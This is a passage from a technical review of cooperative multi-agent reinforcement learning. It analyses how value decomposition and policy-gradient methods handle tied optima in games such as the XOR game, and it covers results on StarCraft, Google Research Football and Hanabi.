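where $\mathbf{q}$ lists all the local utilities and $\mu_\tau$ is the probability that the agents play $\mathbf{a}$.

Two theorems then concern the perfect fits. If the greedy joint action is the optimum, the loss is said to curve upwards in every direction that would change a greedy action, so the fit is stable. If it is not, the second theorem claims that the loss curves downwards in some direction v:

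$$\mathbf{v}^\top H\, \mathbf{v} \approx -\frac{2}{\tau}\bigl[y(\mathbf{u}^*) - y(\mathbf{g})\bigr] < 0$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\mathbf{u}^*$ is the best joint action, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the greedy joint action. The direction v raises an agent's utility for its action in $\mathbf{u}^*$ and lowers its utility for its current greedy action. Such a fit would be a saddle point, and training would eventually leave it.

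The theory assumes a unique optimum, so it does not cover the XOR game, but applying its formula there anyway would give a good result. In every exact fit to the XOR game, each agent strictly prefers one action, because an indifferent agent would give the mixer the same input for a success and a failure. The bracket in the formula is 1 for a fit that leads to a failure and 0 for a fit that leads to either optimum, so once the team reached an optimum, nothing in the formula would move the team away from it. The team would therefore always settle on one of the two optima, and its starting values would determine which. This result requires the inclusion reading of IGM, because under the equality reading every exact fit violates IGM, including those that lead to an optimum.

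### Why the instability theorem fails

The second theorem cannot be correct, even for a unique optimum. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative, and at a perfect fit it is zero. Every perfect fit is therefore a global minimum, where a smooth function cannot curve downwards. Calculating the second derivatives directly gives

$$\mathbf{v}^\top H\, \mathbf{v} = 2\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu_\tau(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{q})\,\bigl(\nabla_{\mathbf{q}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{q}) \cdot \mathbf{v}\bigr)^2 \ge 0$$

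Any term involving a change in the exploration probabilities also contains the fitting error, which is zero at these points. The payoff difference in the theorem therefore drops out.

For example, in the failing fit to the XOR game, agent 1 moves towards switching if its utility for action 1 rises from 0 to 0.1 and its utility for action 2 falls from 1 to 0.9. The values of (1, 2) and (2, 1) then fall from 1 to 0.81, and those of (1, 1) and (2, 2) rise from 0 to 0.01. The loss therefore rises from zero to a positive value, whatever the agents' exploration probabilities.

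The appendix to *Beyond Monotonicity* does not answer this objection. Its proof of the stability theorem calculates the curvature as twice a square, and this calculation does not depend on whether the greedy joint action is optimal. The proof of the instability theorem states a negative curvature without deriving it. It also assumes that the reward rises when one agent switches to its part of the optimum. That assumption is false in the paper's first test game, where the payoff is 12 for (A, A), −12 if only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. If one agent switches from (B, B) to A alone, the reward falls from 0 to −12. The AAAI 2026 version of the paper repeats the main argument and has no appendix.

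The analysis also departs from the algorithm by letting gradient descent reduce the loss by changing how often the agents play each joint action. The algorithm draws past experience from a buffer and adjusts only the value estimates, so this part of the gradient is missing. Near-greedy data could still help before the fit becomes perfect, by changing which errors training corrects first, but showing this would need a different proof.

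### What the experiments support

Because greedy actions may not give the maximum, non-monotonic QMIX uses targets in the style of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. They replace the maximum with the value of the joint action $\mathbf{a}'$ that the agents actually took next:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}')$$

The full method averages such targets over several step counts. This avoids the faulty maximum, but the values now reflect the reward lost to exploration. In the repeated XOR game with γ = 0.9, agents who each play their part of (1, 2) 95 per cent of the time succeed in 90.5 per cent of rounds, so their return is 9.05 instead of 10. The paper lists as a limitation that the method does not correct for actions from older policies in the buffer.

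The first experiments used two one-round games with epsilon-greedy exploration. One is the game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0. The other is:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The learned values imply these results:

| Method | First game: reward | First game: largest error | Second game: reward | Second game: largest error |
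|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-monotonic QMIX | 12 | 0.0 | 12 | 0.0 |
| QMIX | 0 | 24.0 | 10 | 11.9 |
| QPLEX | 12 | 44.9 | 12 | 799.9 |
| QTRAN | 12 | 0.0 | 12 | 0.0 |

The paper counts QPLEX as a failure because its values are so far off, but its greedy actions are optimal in both games, and its errors are all in joint actions that near-greedy agents rarely play. Non-monotonic QMIX does clearly better than QMIX here. The SARSA targets cannot explain the improvement, since a one-round game has no next action. Exploration seems to matter, because the same mixer failed with uniform data. However, the tables show only one set of learned values per method and no success rate, and both games have a unique optimum.

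For longer tasks, the researchers added a curiosity bonus that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. They compared the full method with QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three tasks from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, with five runs of each. It outperformed the other methods on these tasks, but the paper reports the results only as learning curves, without a table of win rates. On two other StarCraft maps, it did no better than QMIX.

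QMIX performed very poorly on one of the hardest maps when only the constraint was removed, without adding the SARSA targets or the curiosity bonus. *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that unconstrained QMIX failed on almost all the StarCraft maps tested and on all four simulated robots. The evidence therefore favours the full combination of changes over the claim that ordinary exploration can replace the constraint.

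### Fitting the good joint actions more closely

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, keep the monotonic mixer and change the fit. They argue that QMIX can already represent an optimal policy, since each agent only has to rank the right action first. It fails because training gives the same importance to errors in good and bad joint actions. They therefore multiply each squared error by a weight, which is either 1 or a smaller number α:

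- Central weighting gives a weight of 1 to the best joint action.
- Optimistic weighting gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that the mixer currently undervalues.

A second, unconstrained network estimates the true joint values. The monotonic mixer selects the next joint action, and the target uses the second network's value for that action.

For each weighting, a theorem states that some α above zero makes the best joint action in the weighted fit match the true best one, whatever the values. The definition of central weighting assumes that the true best action is unique. But the paper's first example is the mirror image of the XOR game, in which matching actions earn 1, so two joint actions tie for best. Rashid and colleagues list two best unweighted fits for this game, both of which solve it. There are four, and in the other two the greedy joint action is a mismatch and fails.

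The weights change which of these fits is best. For the XOR game with α = 0.1, the total weighted squared errors are:

| Weighting | Best fit with (1, 2) greedy | Best fit with (1, 1) greedy |
|---|---|---|
| All joint actions equal | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Weight 1 for (1, 2) only | 0.067 | 0.092 |
| Weight 1 for both optima | 0.167 | 0.095 |

If central weighting favours only one optimum, the team learns to play it. If it favours both, the fit that makes the team fail every time ends up with the lower weighted error, because it overvalues only one failing joint action. The fit that makes the team succeed can raise the value of the second optimum only by overvaluing two.

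Optimistic weighting gives the same errors as the last row, because these fits underestimate optima and overestimate failures. For general α, the error is $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ for the successful fit and $2\alpha/(2+\alpha)$ for the failing one. The failing fit has the smaller error for every α below 1, so the theorem for optimistic weighting is false when optima can tie.

Ties among the learned values can cause trouble even if the optimum is unique:

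| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 1 | 0 |

With central weighting and a small α, one fit gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) a value of about 1.5 and matches the other two joint actions exactly. Its only substantial error is at (1, 1), which adds about 0.25α to the loss. To make (1, 2) the only greedy joint action, agent 2 has to prefer action 2. A monotonic mixer must then assign (2, 2) at least as high a value as (2, 1), which adds at least 0.5α to the loss. The first fit has the lower loss, but it requires agent 2 to prefer action 1, because (2, 1) is worth more than (2, 2). The team therefore plays (1, 1) and earns 1 instead of 1.5.

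In this fit, the true optimum has the highest learned value but shares it with (1, 1). The theorem therefore holds only in the weak sense that the optimum is among the maxima, which is not enough to determine what the agents do. Optimistic weighting leads to the same outcome.

Finding the best joint action exactly would again require a full search, so the practical version of central weighting gives the higher weight to the current greedy joint action and to any other whose target exceeds the greedy one's estimated value. With exact targets, this works well in the XOR game because once (1, 2) is greedy, the target for (2, 1) is equal but not higher, so (2, 1) gets the lower weight. If noise made the target for (2, 1) come out higher half of the time, the average weight of (2, 1) would be 0.55 for α = 0.1. The failing fit would then have the lower error, at 0.094 against 0.147.

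Rashid and colleagues tested both weightings in a hunting game with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for attempting a capture alone. Both solved the task, while QMIX and QPLEX did not. On StarCraft maps, weighting made learning less sensitive to heavy exploration. On one very hard map, however, both weighted versions did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the design of the second network.

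### Weighting several candidates

*POWQMIX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching for a single best joint action by assembling a set of candidates. It adds a recogniser with the same form as QPLEX but allows weights of zero.

Training adjusts the weights and V, the term that does not depend on the actions, while the agents' utilities stay fixed. The advantages are never positive, so V is an upper bound on the recogniser's output. The recogniser can reproduce any value below V, and it assigns exactly V to joint actions whose true value is higher. The candidates are all the joint actions assigned V, and they always include every true optimum. QMIX then trains with a weight of 1 for the candidates and α for all other joint actions.

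In the XOR game, suppose both agents initially prefer action 1. The recogniser's best ceiling is 2/3, the average of 0, 1 and 1, so the candidates are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). With α = 0, the failure at (2, 2) no longer counts towards the error. A fit with (1, 1) greedy has a total squared error of 2/3, while a fit with (1, 2) greedy has 1/2. Once the team switches to (1, 2), the ceiling rises to 1 and the candidates are exactly the two optimal joint actions.

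The recovery theorem assumes that the learned joint value has a unique maximum, but its proof doesn't need the task to have a unique optimum. It treats the true optima as a set and shows that the candidates shrink to that set. The theorem is the only one of these recovery results that allows for tied optima in the task.

The theorem still does not establish whether gradient descent can find the better fit. With α = 0, the loss also constrains the final fit only weakly. Once only the two optima count towards the loss, a fit that gives all four joint actions a value of about 1 has almost no error, whichever one is greedy. A team that has reached (1, 2) has no error to correct and will tend to stay there, but the loss does not penalise a drift towards (1, 1) until the recogniser detects it and makes (1, 1) a candidate again.

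The experiments cover a near-tie, but not an exact one. One game has a payoff of 8 for (A, A), 7.9 for (C, C), −12 if only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. With uniform data, POWQMIX and central weighting chose (A, A), while QMIX, QPLEX and optimistic weighting chose (C, C). The result for optimistic weighting is not a fair test of its theorem, which requires a positive α, because Huang and colleagues set α to 0. At that setting, overvaluing a joint action is not penalized, which would explain why the learned value of (C, C) was 16.8.

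In a hunting game with penalties of 3, 4 and 5 for attempting a capture alone, POWQMIX was the only method that consistently learned the best policy. Huang and colleagues also enlarged the competing methods' networks to rule out network size as the reason for this result. Larger networks helped the two versions of Weighted QMIX in the hunting game but made them worse on StarCraft.

### Searching for a good joint action

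DAVE (Xu et al.) drops IGM and gives each agent two networks. The "alter ego" network supplies utilities to an unconstrained mixer, and the "ego" network is a policy that chooses the agent's actions. The utilities no longer need to rank the agent's actions, so a fit such as $(q_1-q_2)^2$ does no harm.

To train the policies, the algorithm draws M joint actions from them in each situation, scores these with the mixer and picks the best. It then updates each agent's policy to make that agent's part of the chosen joint action more likely. For the targets, it averages the joint values of the M samples instead of taking a maximum.

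The search finds a particular joint action $\mathbf{u}^*$ with probability

$$1 - \bigl(1 - \pi(\mathbf{u}^*)\bigr)^M$$

where π is the probability of drawing it once. Tied optima make the search easier, because any of them will do. In the permutation game with four agents who choose at random, 9.4 per cent of joint actions succeed, so ten draws include a success 63 per cent of the time and a hundred draws almost always do.

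Independent policies must still settle on the same optimum. In the XOR game, suppose the mixer has learned the payoffs exactly and DAVE picks at random among the successful samples. If each agent plays its part of (1, 2) with probability 0.6, then (1, 2) comes up in 36 per cent of draws and (2, 1) in 16 per cent. So (1, 2) makes up 69 per cent of the successes, and both agents move further towards it. If both agents instead lean towards action 1, the two optima come up equally often and both policies move back towards even odds. Any small shared leaning towards one optimum then grows. DAVE should therefore settle on one optimum, which makes it a promising method for ties, although Xu and colleagues did not test it on the XOR game.

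Their guarantee is weaker than this, since it is only that the chance of drawing an optimum grows with M. It doesn't assume that the mixer's scores are accurate or that M is practical. One of their simulated robots has 17 joints with 31 possible actions each, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$ joint actions. A hundred random draws from that many have almost no chance of finding a unique optimum, so the policies have to improve in small steps.

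A poor early value estimate can also keep agents from ever picking an optimal joint action. Xu and colleagues therefore train a network to reconstruct familiar situations and actions, and encourage the agents to try joint actions that it reconstructs badly. In a multi-step game with a best possible return of 13, DAVE learned the optimal policy, while most other methods stopped at 10. Without the extra exploration, DAVE did noticeably worse but still better than the other methods.

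On StarCraft, DAVE was not the best method on easy maps but did significantly better than the others on several hard ones. It failed on all three maps used to test the sample size M when M = 1, but did well with M = 10, and larger samples brought diminishing gains. DAVE also outperformed QMIX with only the constraint removed, which suggests that its results depend on the search as well as the freer mixer.

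### Rewarding randomness

To encourage exploration, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's behaviour is. For a single controller in a one-round game, the best policy chooses each joint action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a})/T}$, where the temperature T sets the size of the bonus.

In the XOR game, this policy divides most of its probability equally between (1, 2) and (2, 1). A controller that chooses for both agents can do that, but agents who draw their actions independently cannot. If each copies its own share of the joint policy, both toss a coin and fail half of the time. Independent agents can do better by leaning towards one optimum, but only if the bonus is small:

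| Temperature T | Success rate of the best joint policy | Success rate of the best independent policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |

At T = 0.5 and above, the entropy bonus outweighs the benefit of coordinating, and independent agents can do no better than each tossing a coin. Independence also hurts coordination when the total entropy is fixed. A controller that picks one of the two optima by coin toss never fails, while two independent agents with the same total entropy, split equally, would fail about one time in five.

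*ME-IGM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different conflict between entropy and IGM. Earlier maximum-entropy methods train stochastic policies alongside the local utilities, and a policy may end up giving more probability to an action with lower utility. ME-IGM prevents this by passing each agent's utilities through a small network with non-negative weights, which preserves their order. A softmax of the result gives the agent's exploration policy. After training, the agents take their greedy actions.

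The transformed utilities should add up to the joint value, and Chen and colleagues prove that each policy update can lower the value by an amount that depends on the largest gap between the two. If the mixer has learned the XOR payoffs, this gap is at least 0.5, because no sum can fit them more closely. The method therefore keeps each agent's policy consistent with its own utilities but does not coordinate the actions that different agents sample. Since the agents eventually act greedily, failures during exploration need not persist. But a strong entropy bonus makes the training data more uniform, and on uniform data QMIX's successful and failing fits have the same error.

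The ME-IGM experiments use the matrix game from Son and colleagues, which has a unique optimum at (A, A). ME-IGM with QMIX's mixer learned to play this joint action. FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method, learned all the payoffs correctly, but each agent's policy chose A only 21 per cent of the time.

On SMACv2, the two versions of ME-IGM, built on QMIX and QPLEX, had between them the highest win rate in 14 of 15 scenarios among methods that learn without imitation. The QMIX and QPLEX figures in that comparison come from earlier work by others. Chen and colleagues also ran QMIX themselves in three scenarios, with these win rates in per cent:

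| Scenario | QMIX, earlier work | QMIX, own runs | Entropy bonus only | ME-IGM with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 70 | 68 | 73 | 74 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 58 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 37 | 41 | 40 | 48 |

Compared with their own runs, the gains are 2 to 7 percentage points, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points over four runs. The order-preserving step seems to help most in the Zerg scenario, but the differences in the other two are too small to distinguish from chance.

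## Separate policies trained by policy gradient

Policy gradient methods give each agent a policy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions. Training adjusts these probabilities directly to raise the team's expected return, so it doesn't require a joint value that splits into local utilities. In the XOR game, two separate policies converge to one optimum without having to represent the other.

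### How policy gradient works

The team plays some episodes with its current policies, and training then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. For agent i with policy $\pi_i$ and parameters $\theta_i$, and leaving out discounting, the update follows an estimate of

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Bigr]$$

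$J$ is the expected return, and $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The baseline $b_t$ estimates the average return from the current situation. It makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. A network called the critic usually learns the baseline. The critic can use the full state because the agents don't need the critic after training. It needs no mixer because it predicts how well the current policies do in a situation rather than the value of each joint action.

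The formula averages over the current policies, so experience from much older policies is of little use. Researchers have therefore often considered policy gradient less sample-efficient than Q-learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy gradient method, uses each batch of data for several updates but limits how much the policy can change. MAPPO is the multi-agent form of PPO, with a central critic, and Fu and colleagues built their experiments on it.

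### From a shared preference to one optimum

Let p be the probability that agent 1 takes action 1, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected payoff in the XOR game is

$$J(p,q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q - 2pq$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p$$

For agent 1, action 1 succeeds with probability 1 − q and action 2 with probability q. Agent 1 therefore moves towards action 1 if its partner takes that action less than half the time, and away from it otherwise.

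Both derivatives are zero only at (1/2, 1/2), where each agent tosses a coin and the team earns 0.5 on average. Rewriting the payoff shows what kind of point this is:

$$J(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\bigl(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\bigl(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

If both probabilities rise by ε from 1/2, the payoff falls by 2ε², but if one rises by ε and the other falls by ε, the payoff rises by 2ε². The point where both probabilities are 1/2 is therefore a saddle point.

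Suppose both agents start out favouring action 1, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.55. With a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the probabilities, training goes as follows:

| Updates | p | q | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.582 | 0.495 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.663 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.040 | 0.927 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first both probabilities fall. Agent 2 has the weaker preference and drops below 0.5 first, and the gradient then pushes agent 1 back toward action 1. Each update before the last multiplies the difference between p and q by 1.2 and shrinks the agents' shared preference by a fifth. The team ends at (1, 2) if p starts above q and at (2, 1) if p starts below q. With exactly equal probabilities and exact gradients, the agents would end up at the saddle, but noise in sampled episodes soon separates them.

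In practice, policies usually apply a softmax to the network's outputs. This multiplies the two derivatives by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), which changes how fast each agent's policy moves but not its direction. At p = 0.999 the factor is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. A team that starts with a probability near 1 on a bad joint action can therefore take a long time to leave it.

Fu and colleagues sketch a proof that separate policies can learn an optimum of the XOR game. They use a known result that noisy gradient methods can escape saddle points, together with the claim that any suboptimal pair of policies has a better pair nearby. The second claim is easy to check for two agents. If p is at least q, raising p by ε and lowering q by ε changes the payoff by 2ε(p − q) + 2ε², which is positive. If one probability is already at its limit, changing only the other increases the payoff.

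Policy gradient uses the payoffs directly, so fitting errors cannot inflate the value of (1, 1) as they can in QMIX. But this advantage is narrower than the theorems suggest, because VDN, QMIX and QPLEX also settled on one optimum when trained on epsilon-greedy data.

In the four-agent permutation game, separate policies also became deterministic, settling on one of the 24 optima in every run that Fu and colleagues report.

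A large entropy bonus prevents this, since a coefficient α of 0.5 or more leaves independent agents choosing each action with probability 1/2 in the XOR game. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) generalize this result in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They prove that in any Dec-POMDP, above some finite α, exact policy gradient with one softmax per history reaches the same joint policy from every start, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. Taking each agent's most likely action after training doesn't solve the XOR game, because both actions are equally likely. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for their separate policies on the larger tasks, which would be far below the threshold for XOR payoffs.

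### Two agents with one policy

Researchers often train a single network for all agents, which needs fewer parameters and gives the network more data. In the XOR game, two agents with the same policy and no observations both take action 1 with the same probability α. Fu and colleagues show in one line that such a team fails at least half of the time:

$$J = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A shared policy restricts training to the line p = q, where the saddle is the highest point. By the same argument, n agents that share a policy in the permutation game cannot succeed more often than they would by choosing at random.

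The limit depends on the agents having identical inputs. Adding an agent identity, typically a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position, lets one network compute a different policy for each agent. In the XOR game, this allows p and q to be adjusted independently. Random starting weights almost always make p and q slightly different, and training then amplifies the difference. Fully separate networks also allow different policies, but each learns only from its own agent's data.

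In the Bridge game, where one agent has to let the other cross first, Fu and colleagues obtained these returns over three seeds:

| Policy | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no identity | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Shared, with identity | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Separate networks | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | |

With separate networks, the same agent always crossed first. The shared policy did worse, but not disastrously, which its random choice of actions would explain. Two agents in mirrored positions have the same action probabilities but sample their actions independently. Once one steps aside and the other advances, their observations differ and the policy can treat them differently, so the agents mainly lose time. A shared greedy network doesn't sample its actions, so it can't separate the agents this way.

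Later work found that an identity makes different policies possible but does not ensure that training finds them. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, used a relative of the XOR game in which an agent earns 1 if nobody else takes its action and 1/k if k agents take it. They repeated the game for ten steps per episode and let all agents see the previous joint action. The average rewards over ten seeds were:

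| Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no identity | Shared, with identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Without identities, all agents apparently took the same action, since the rewards are almost exactly 1/n. With identities, they did only somewhat better. Tessera and colleagues trace this to conflicting gradients. The same weights process the observation and the identity, so an update that makes action 1 more likely for agent 1 can also make it more likely for agent 2, when it should become less likely. A network that received only the identity did better and showed almost no gradient conflict. In the one-round version of the game, where there is nothing to observe, a shared policy with identities came close to the best reward. The one-round result agrees with the theory of Fu and colleagues, but the results from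 the longer game limit how far that theory carries over to longer tasks.

Tessera and colleagues propose HyperMARL, which uses a second network to generate the weights of each agent's policy from that agent's identity. In a task where four agents should each collect different food, HyperMARL performed as well as separate networks, while the ordinary shared network with identities performed poorly.

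### StarCraft and football

Fu and colleagues also compared policy gradient with value decomposition on ten StarCraft maps. RODE, their comparison method, builds on value decomposition and assigns roles to agents. These are some of the median win rates over six seeds, in per cent:

| Map | Shared | With identity | Separate | RODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| corridor | 92.6 | 100.0 | 82.2 | 65.6 |
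| 6h_vs_8z | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 | 78.1 |
| MMM2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 96.8 |

Fu and colleagues count nine of the ten maps as wins for policy gradient. In their table, the version with identities beats RODE on seven maps, ties with it at 100 per cent on two and loses on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Separate networks, the version in their XOR theorem, beat RODE on only two maps and did worse than the shared policy without identities on seven. If the main difficulty were tied optima that require agents to act differently, the shared policy should have come last. Fu and colleagues attribute the weak results of separate networks on larger teams to model size.

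In Google Research Football, the comparison was with CDS, which adds exploration rewards to QMIX or QPLEX. Some of the median win rates, again in per cent over six seeds, were:

| Scenario | With identity | Separate | CDS on QMIX | CDS on QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 75.1 |
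| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 83.5 | 86.8 |

The better of the two policy versions won in five of the six scenarios, but value decomposition was far ahead in pass and shoot, which has only two agents. Fu and colleagues suspect that rewards for moving closer to the goal led the policies to a poor local optimum. In a further test, HAPPO, a policy-gradient method that updates the agents one after another, won 93.5 per cent of the time in this scenario. That test used a shared reward, while the main comparison gave each agent its own. The main football results therefore do not quite concern the standard problem, in which the whole team receives one reward.

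Neither benchmark shows how much tied optima matter. Fu and colleagues call both "intuitively multi-modal" because professional players have different styles, but those styles need not be equally good or require agents to choose at the same moment. Tessera and colleagues classify their own StarCraft-style tasks as ones where agents should behave alike, because shared policies had already done best on them. The rankings also date from 2022 and exclude newer value-decomposition methods such as Q+FIX and ME-IGM. The results do establish that policy gradient was competitive on common benchmarks, which some researchers had doubted.

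### When the optima are not equally good

A team that settles on either optimum of the XOR game loses nothing, because both pay 1. Ye and colleagues prove that the same process can hold a team at an inferior joint action when the payoffs differ. They illustrate this with the following game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 5 | −30 |
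| **Agent 1: C** | −30 | −30 | 1 |

Suppose both agents always play B and then each shifts a small probability ε to A. The expected payoff becomes

$$5(1-\varepsilon)^2 - 60\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + 10\,\varepsilon^2 = 5 - 70\varepsilon + 75\varepsilon^2$$

At ε = 0.01 this is 4.31. The shift leaves the agents better off only if both play A more than 93 per cent of the time, and the gradient carries no information about payoffs so far from the current policies. The same reasoning applies if both play C.

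Agents can settle on the worse optimum even in a game without penalties. The formal proof uses a game with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With two actions, let p and q be the agents' probabilities of taking the better one, so that the expected reward is (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq. The derivatives with respect to p and q are 3q − 1 and 3p − 1, so each agent moves towards the better action only if its partner takes that action more than a third of the time. From p = q = 0.2, both probabilities fall to zero and the team's reward is 1 instead of 2. From p = q = 0.5, the team reaches the better optimum.

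Ye and colleagues then show that a neighbourhood around each inferior diagonal policy has this effect if the steps are small enough. The theorem does not establish how often training starts in such a neighbourhood. In the 10, 5, 1 game, agents that start by playing each action equally often average −16.7 with A, −18.3 with B and −19.7 with C, so they move towards the best outcome. But the margin is small, and B averages more than A if the partner plays B at least 15 per cent more often than A.

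The start is less favourable in Son and colleagues' game, where (A, A) gives a reward of 8 but the reward is −12 if only one agent plays A. Against a random partner, A averages −5.3 and the other actions −4. In Ye and colleagues' run, MAPPO settled on B and C, with a reward of 0. Both agents still mixed these two actions, since all four combinations give the same reward. Policy gradient pushes agents to choose between optima that cannot be mixed, as in the XOR game, but it does not push them to choose when every combination works equally well.

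Policy gradient also avoids a problem that affects QPLEX. In the game with payoffs of −20, 10, 10 and 9, QPLEX can get stuck at (2, 2), which has a payoff of 9. With separate policies, an agent gains by moving to action 1 whenever its partner takes action 1 less than one time in 31. The joint action (2, 2) is therefore not a local optimum, and one of the agents eventually switches.

Ye and colleagues designed a StarCraft map around a trap of the first kind. Three units face an enemy that explodes and a weaker one that stands closer. They can avoid the explosion only if all three fire at the exploding enemy, and a unit that switches to it alone only slows the attack on the weaker one. MAPPO stayed with the inferior strategy. Ye and colleagues also report that MAPPO got stuck on the standard map 1c3s5z, but all three of Fu and colleagues' MAPPO-based versions reached median win rates of at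 least 97 per cent there, so that failure probably has more to do with the implementation or settings than with the map.

### A convention fixed in advance

The designers can also break the tie themselves. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) discusses coordination by imposed conventions, or social laws. One such convention fixes an order for the agents and for their actions. Each agent then lists the optimal joint actions and plays its part in the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the XOR game the list is (1, 2) and (2, 1), so agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. In the permutation game with four agents, the convention selects (1, 2, 3, 4).

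The agents do not need to communicate when they act, but they need a lot of common knowledge. Each agent must know its place in the order, the labels must mean the same thing to every agent, and all agents must see the same situation and know every optimal joint action in it. Knowing every optimal joint action requires the full joint value, which decomposition was supposed to avoid.

Small errors can also make the convention fail if each agent has its own estimates. Suppose agent 1 values (1, 2) at 1 and (2, 1) at 0.999, while agent 2 has these values reversed. Each agent then finds only one best joint action. Agent 1 plays its part of (1, 2) and agent 2 plays its part of (2, 1), so both take action 1. Giving every agent a copy of the same learned values prevents this if they also have the same information.

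### Teams that train separately

Agents that train together settle on a convention, but different teams may settle on different ones. If half of all teams settle on (1, 2) in the XOR game and half on (2, 1), every team earns 1, but a pair made up of agent 1 from one team and agent 2 from another earns only 0.5 on average. In the permutation game, four agents from four separately trained teams would do no better than random choice.

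In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) study this problem for agents that meet for the first time and cannot adapt. In their lever game, two players each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together pick one of the nine, but two agents that each learned to do this separately match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can single out without an agreement.

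Other-Play leads agents to that choice by changing the training objective. It assumes a known set Φ of symmetries, which are relabellings of actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. During training, an agent plays with a partner whose policy has undergone a random relabelling φ:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim \Phi}\, J\bigl(\pi_1, \varphi(\pi_2)\bigr)$$

A policy that depends on an arbitrary label then scores badly even with its own partner.

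Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange limited hints. The colours are interchangeable, so any convention about colours has equally good counterparts. The base method was SAD, a form of Q-learning, and the maximum score is 25:

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
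| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows that Q-learning can find one of many equally good conventions. Hanabi is easier than the XOR game in this respect because players move in turn, so they never have to break a tie simultaneously. Fu and colleagues later found that policy gradient with identities did about as well as or better than SAD and VDN in Hanabi with two to five players. Those scores are for agents that trained together, so they don't show whether policy gradient helps agents play with partners they didn't train with.

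Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one. But the method requires the symmetries to be known beforehand, and Forkel and colleagues note that even then several incompatible policies can be optimal under its objective. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 when they came from the same run and 17.36 when they came from three different runs.

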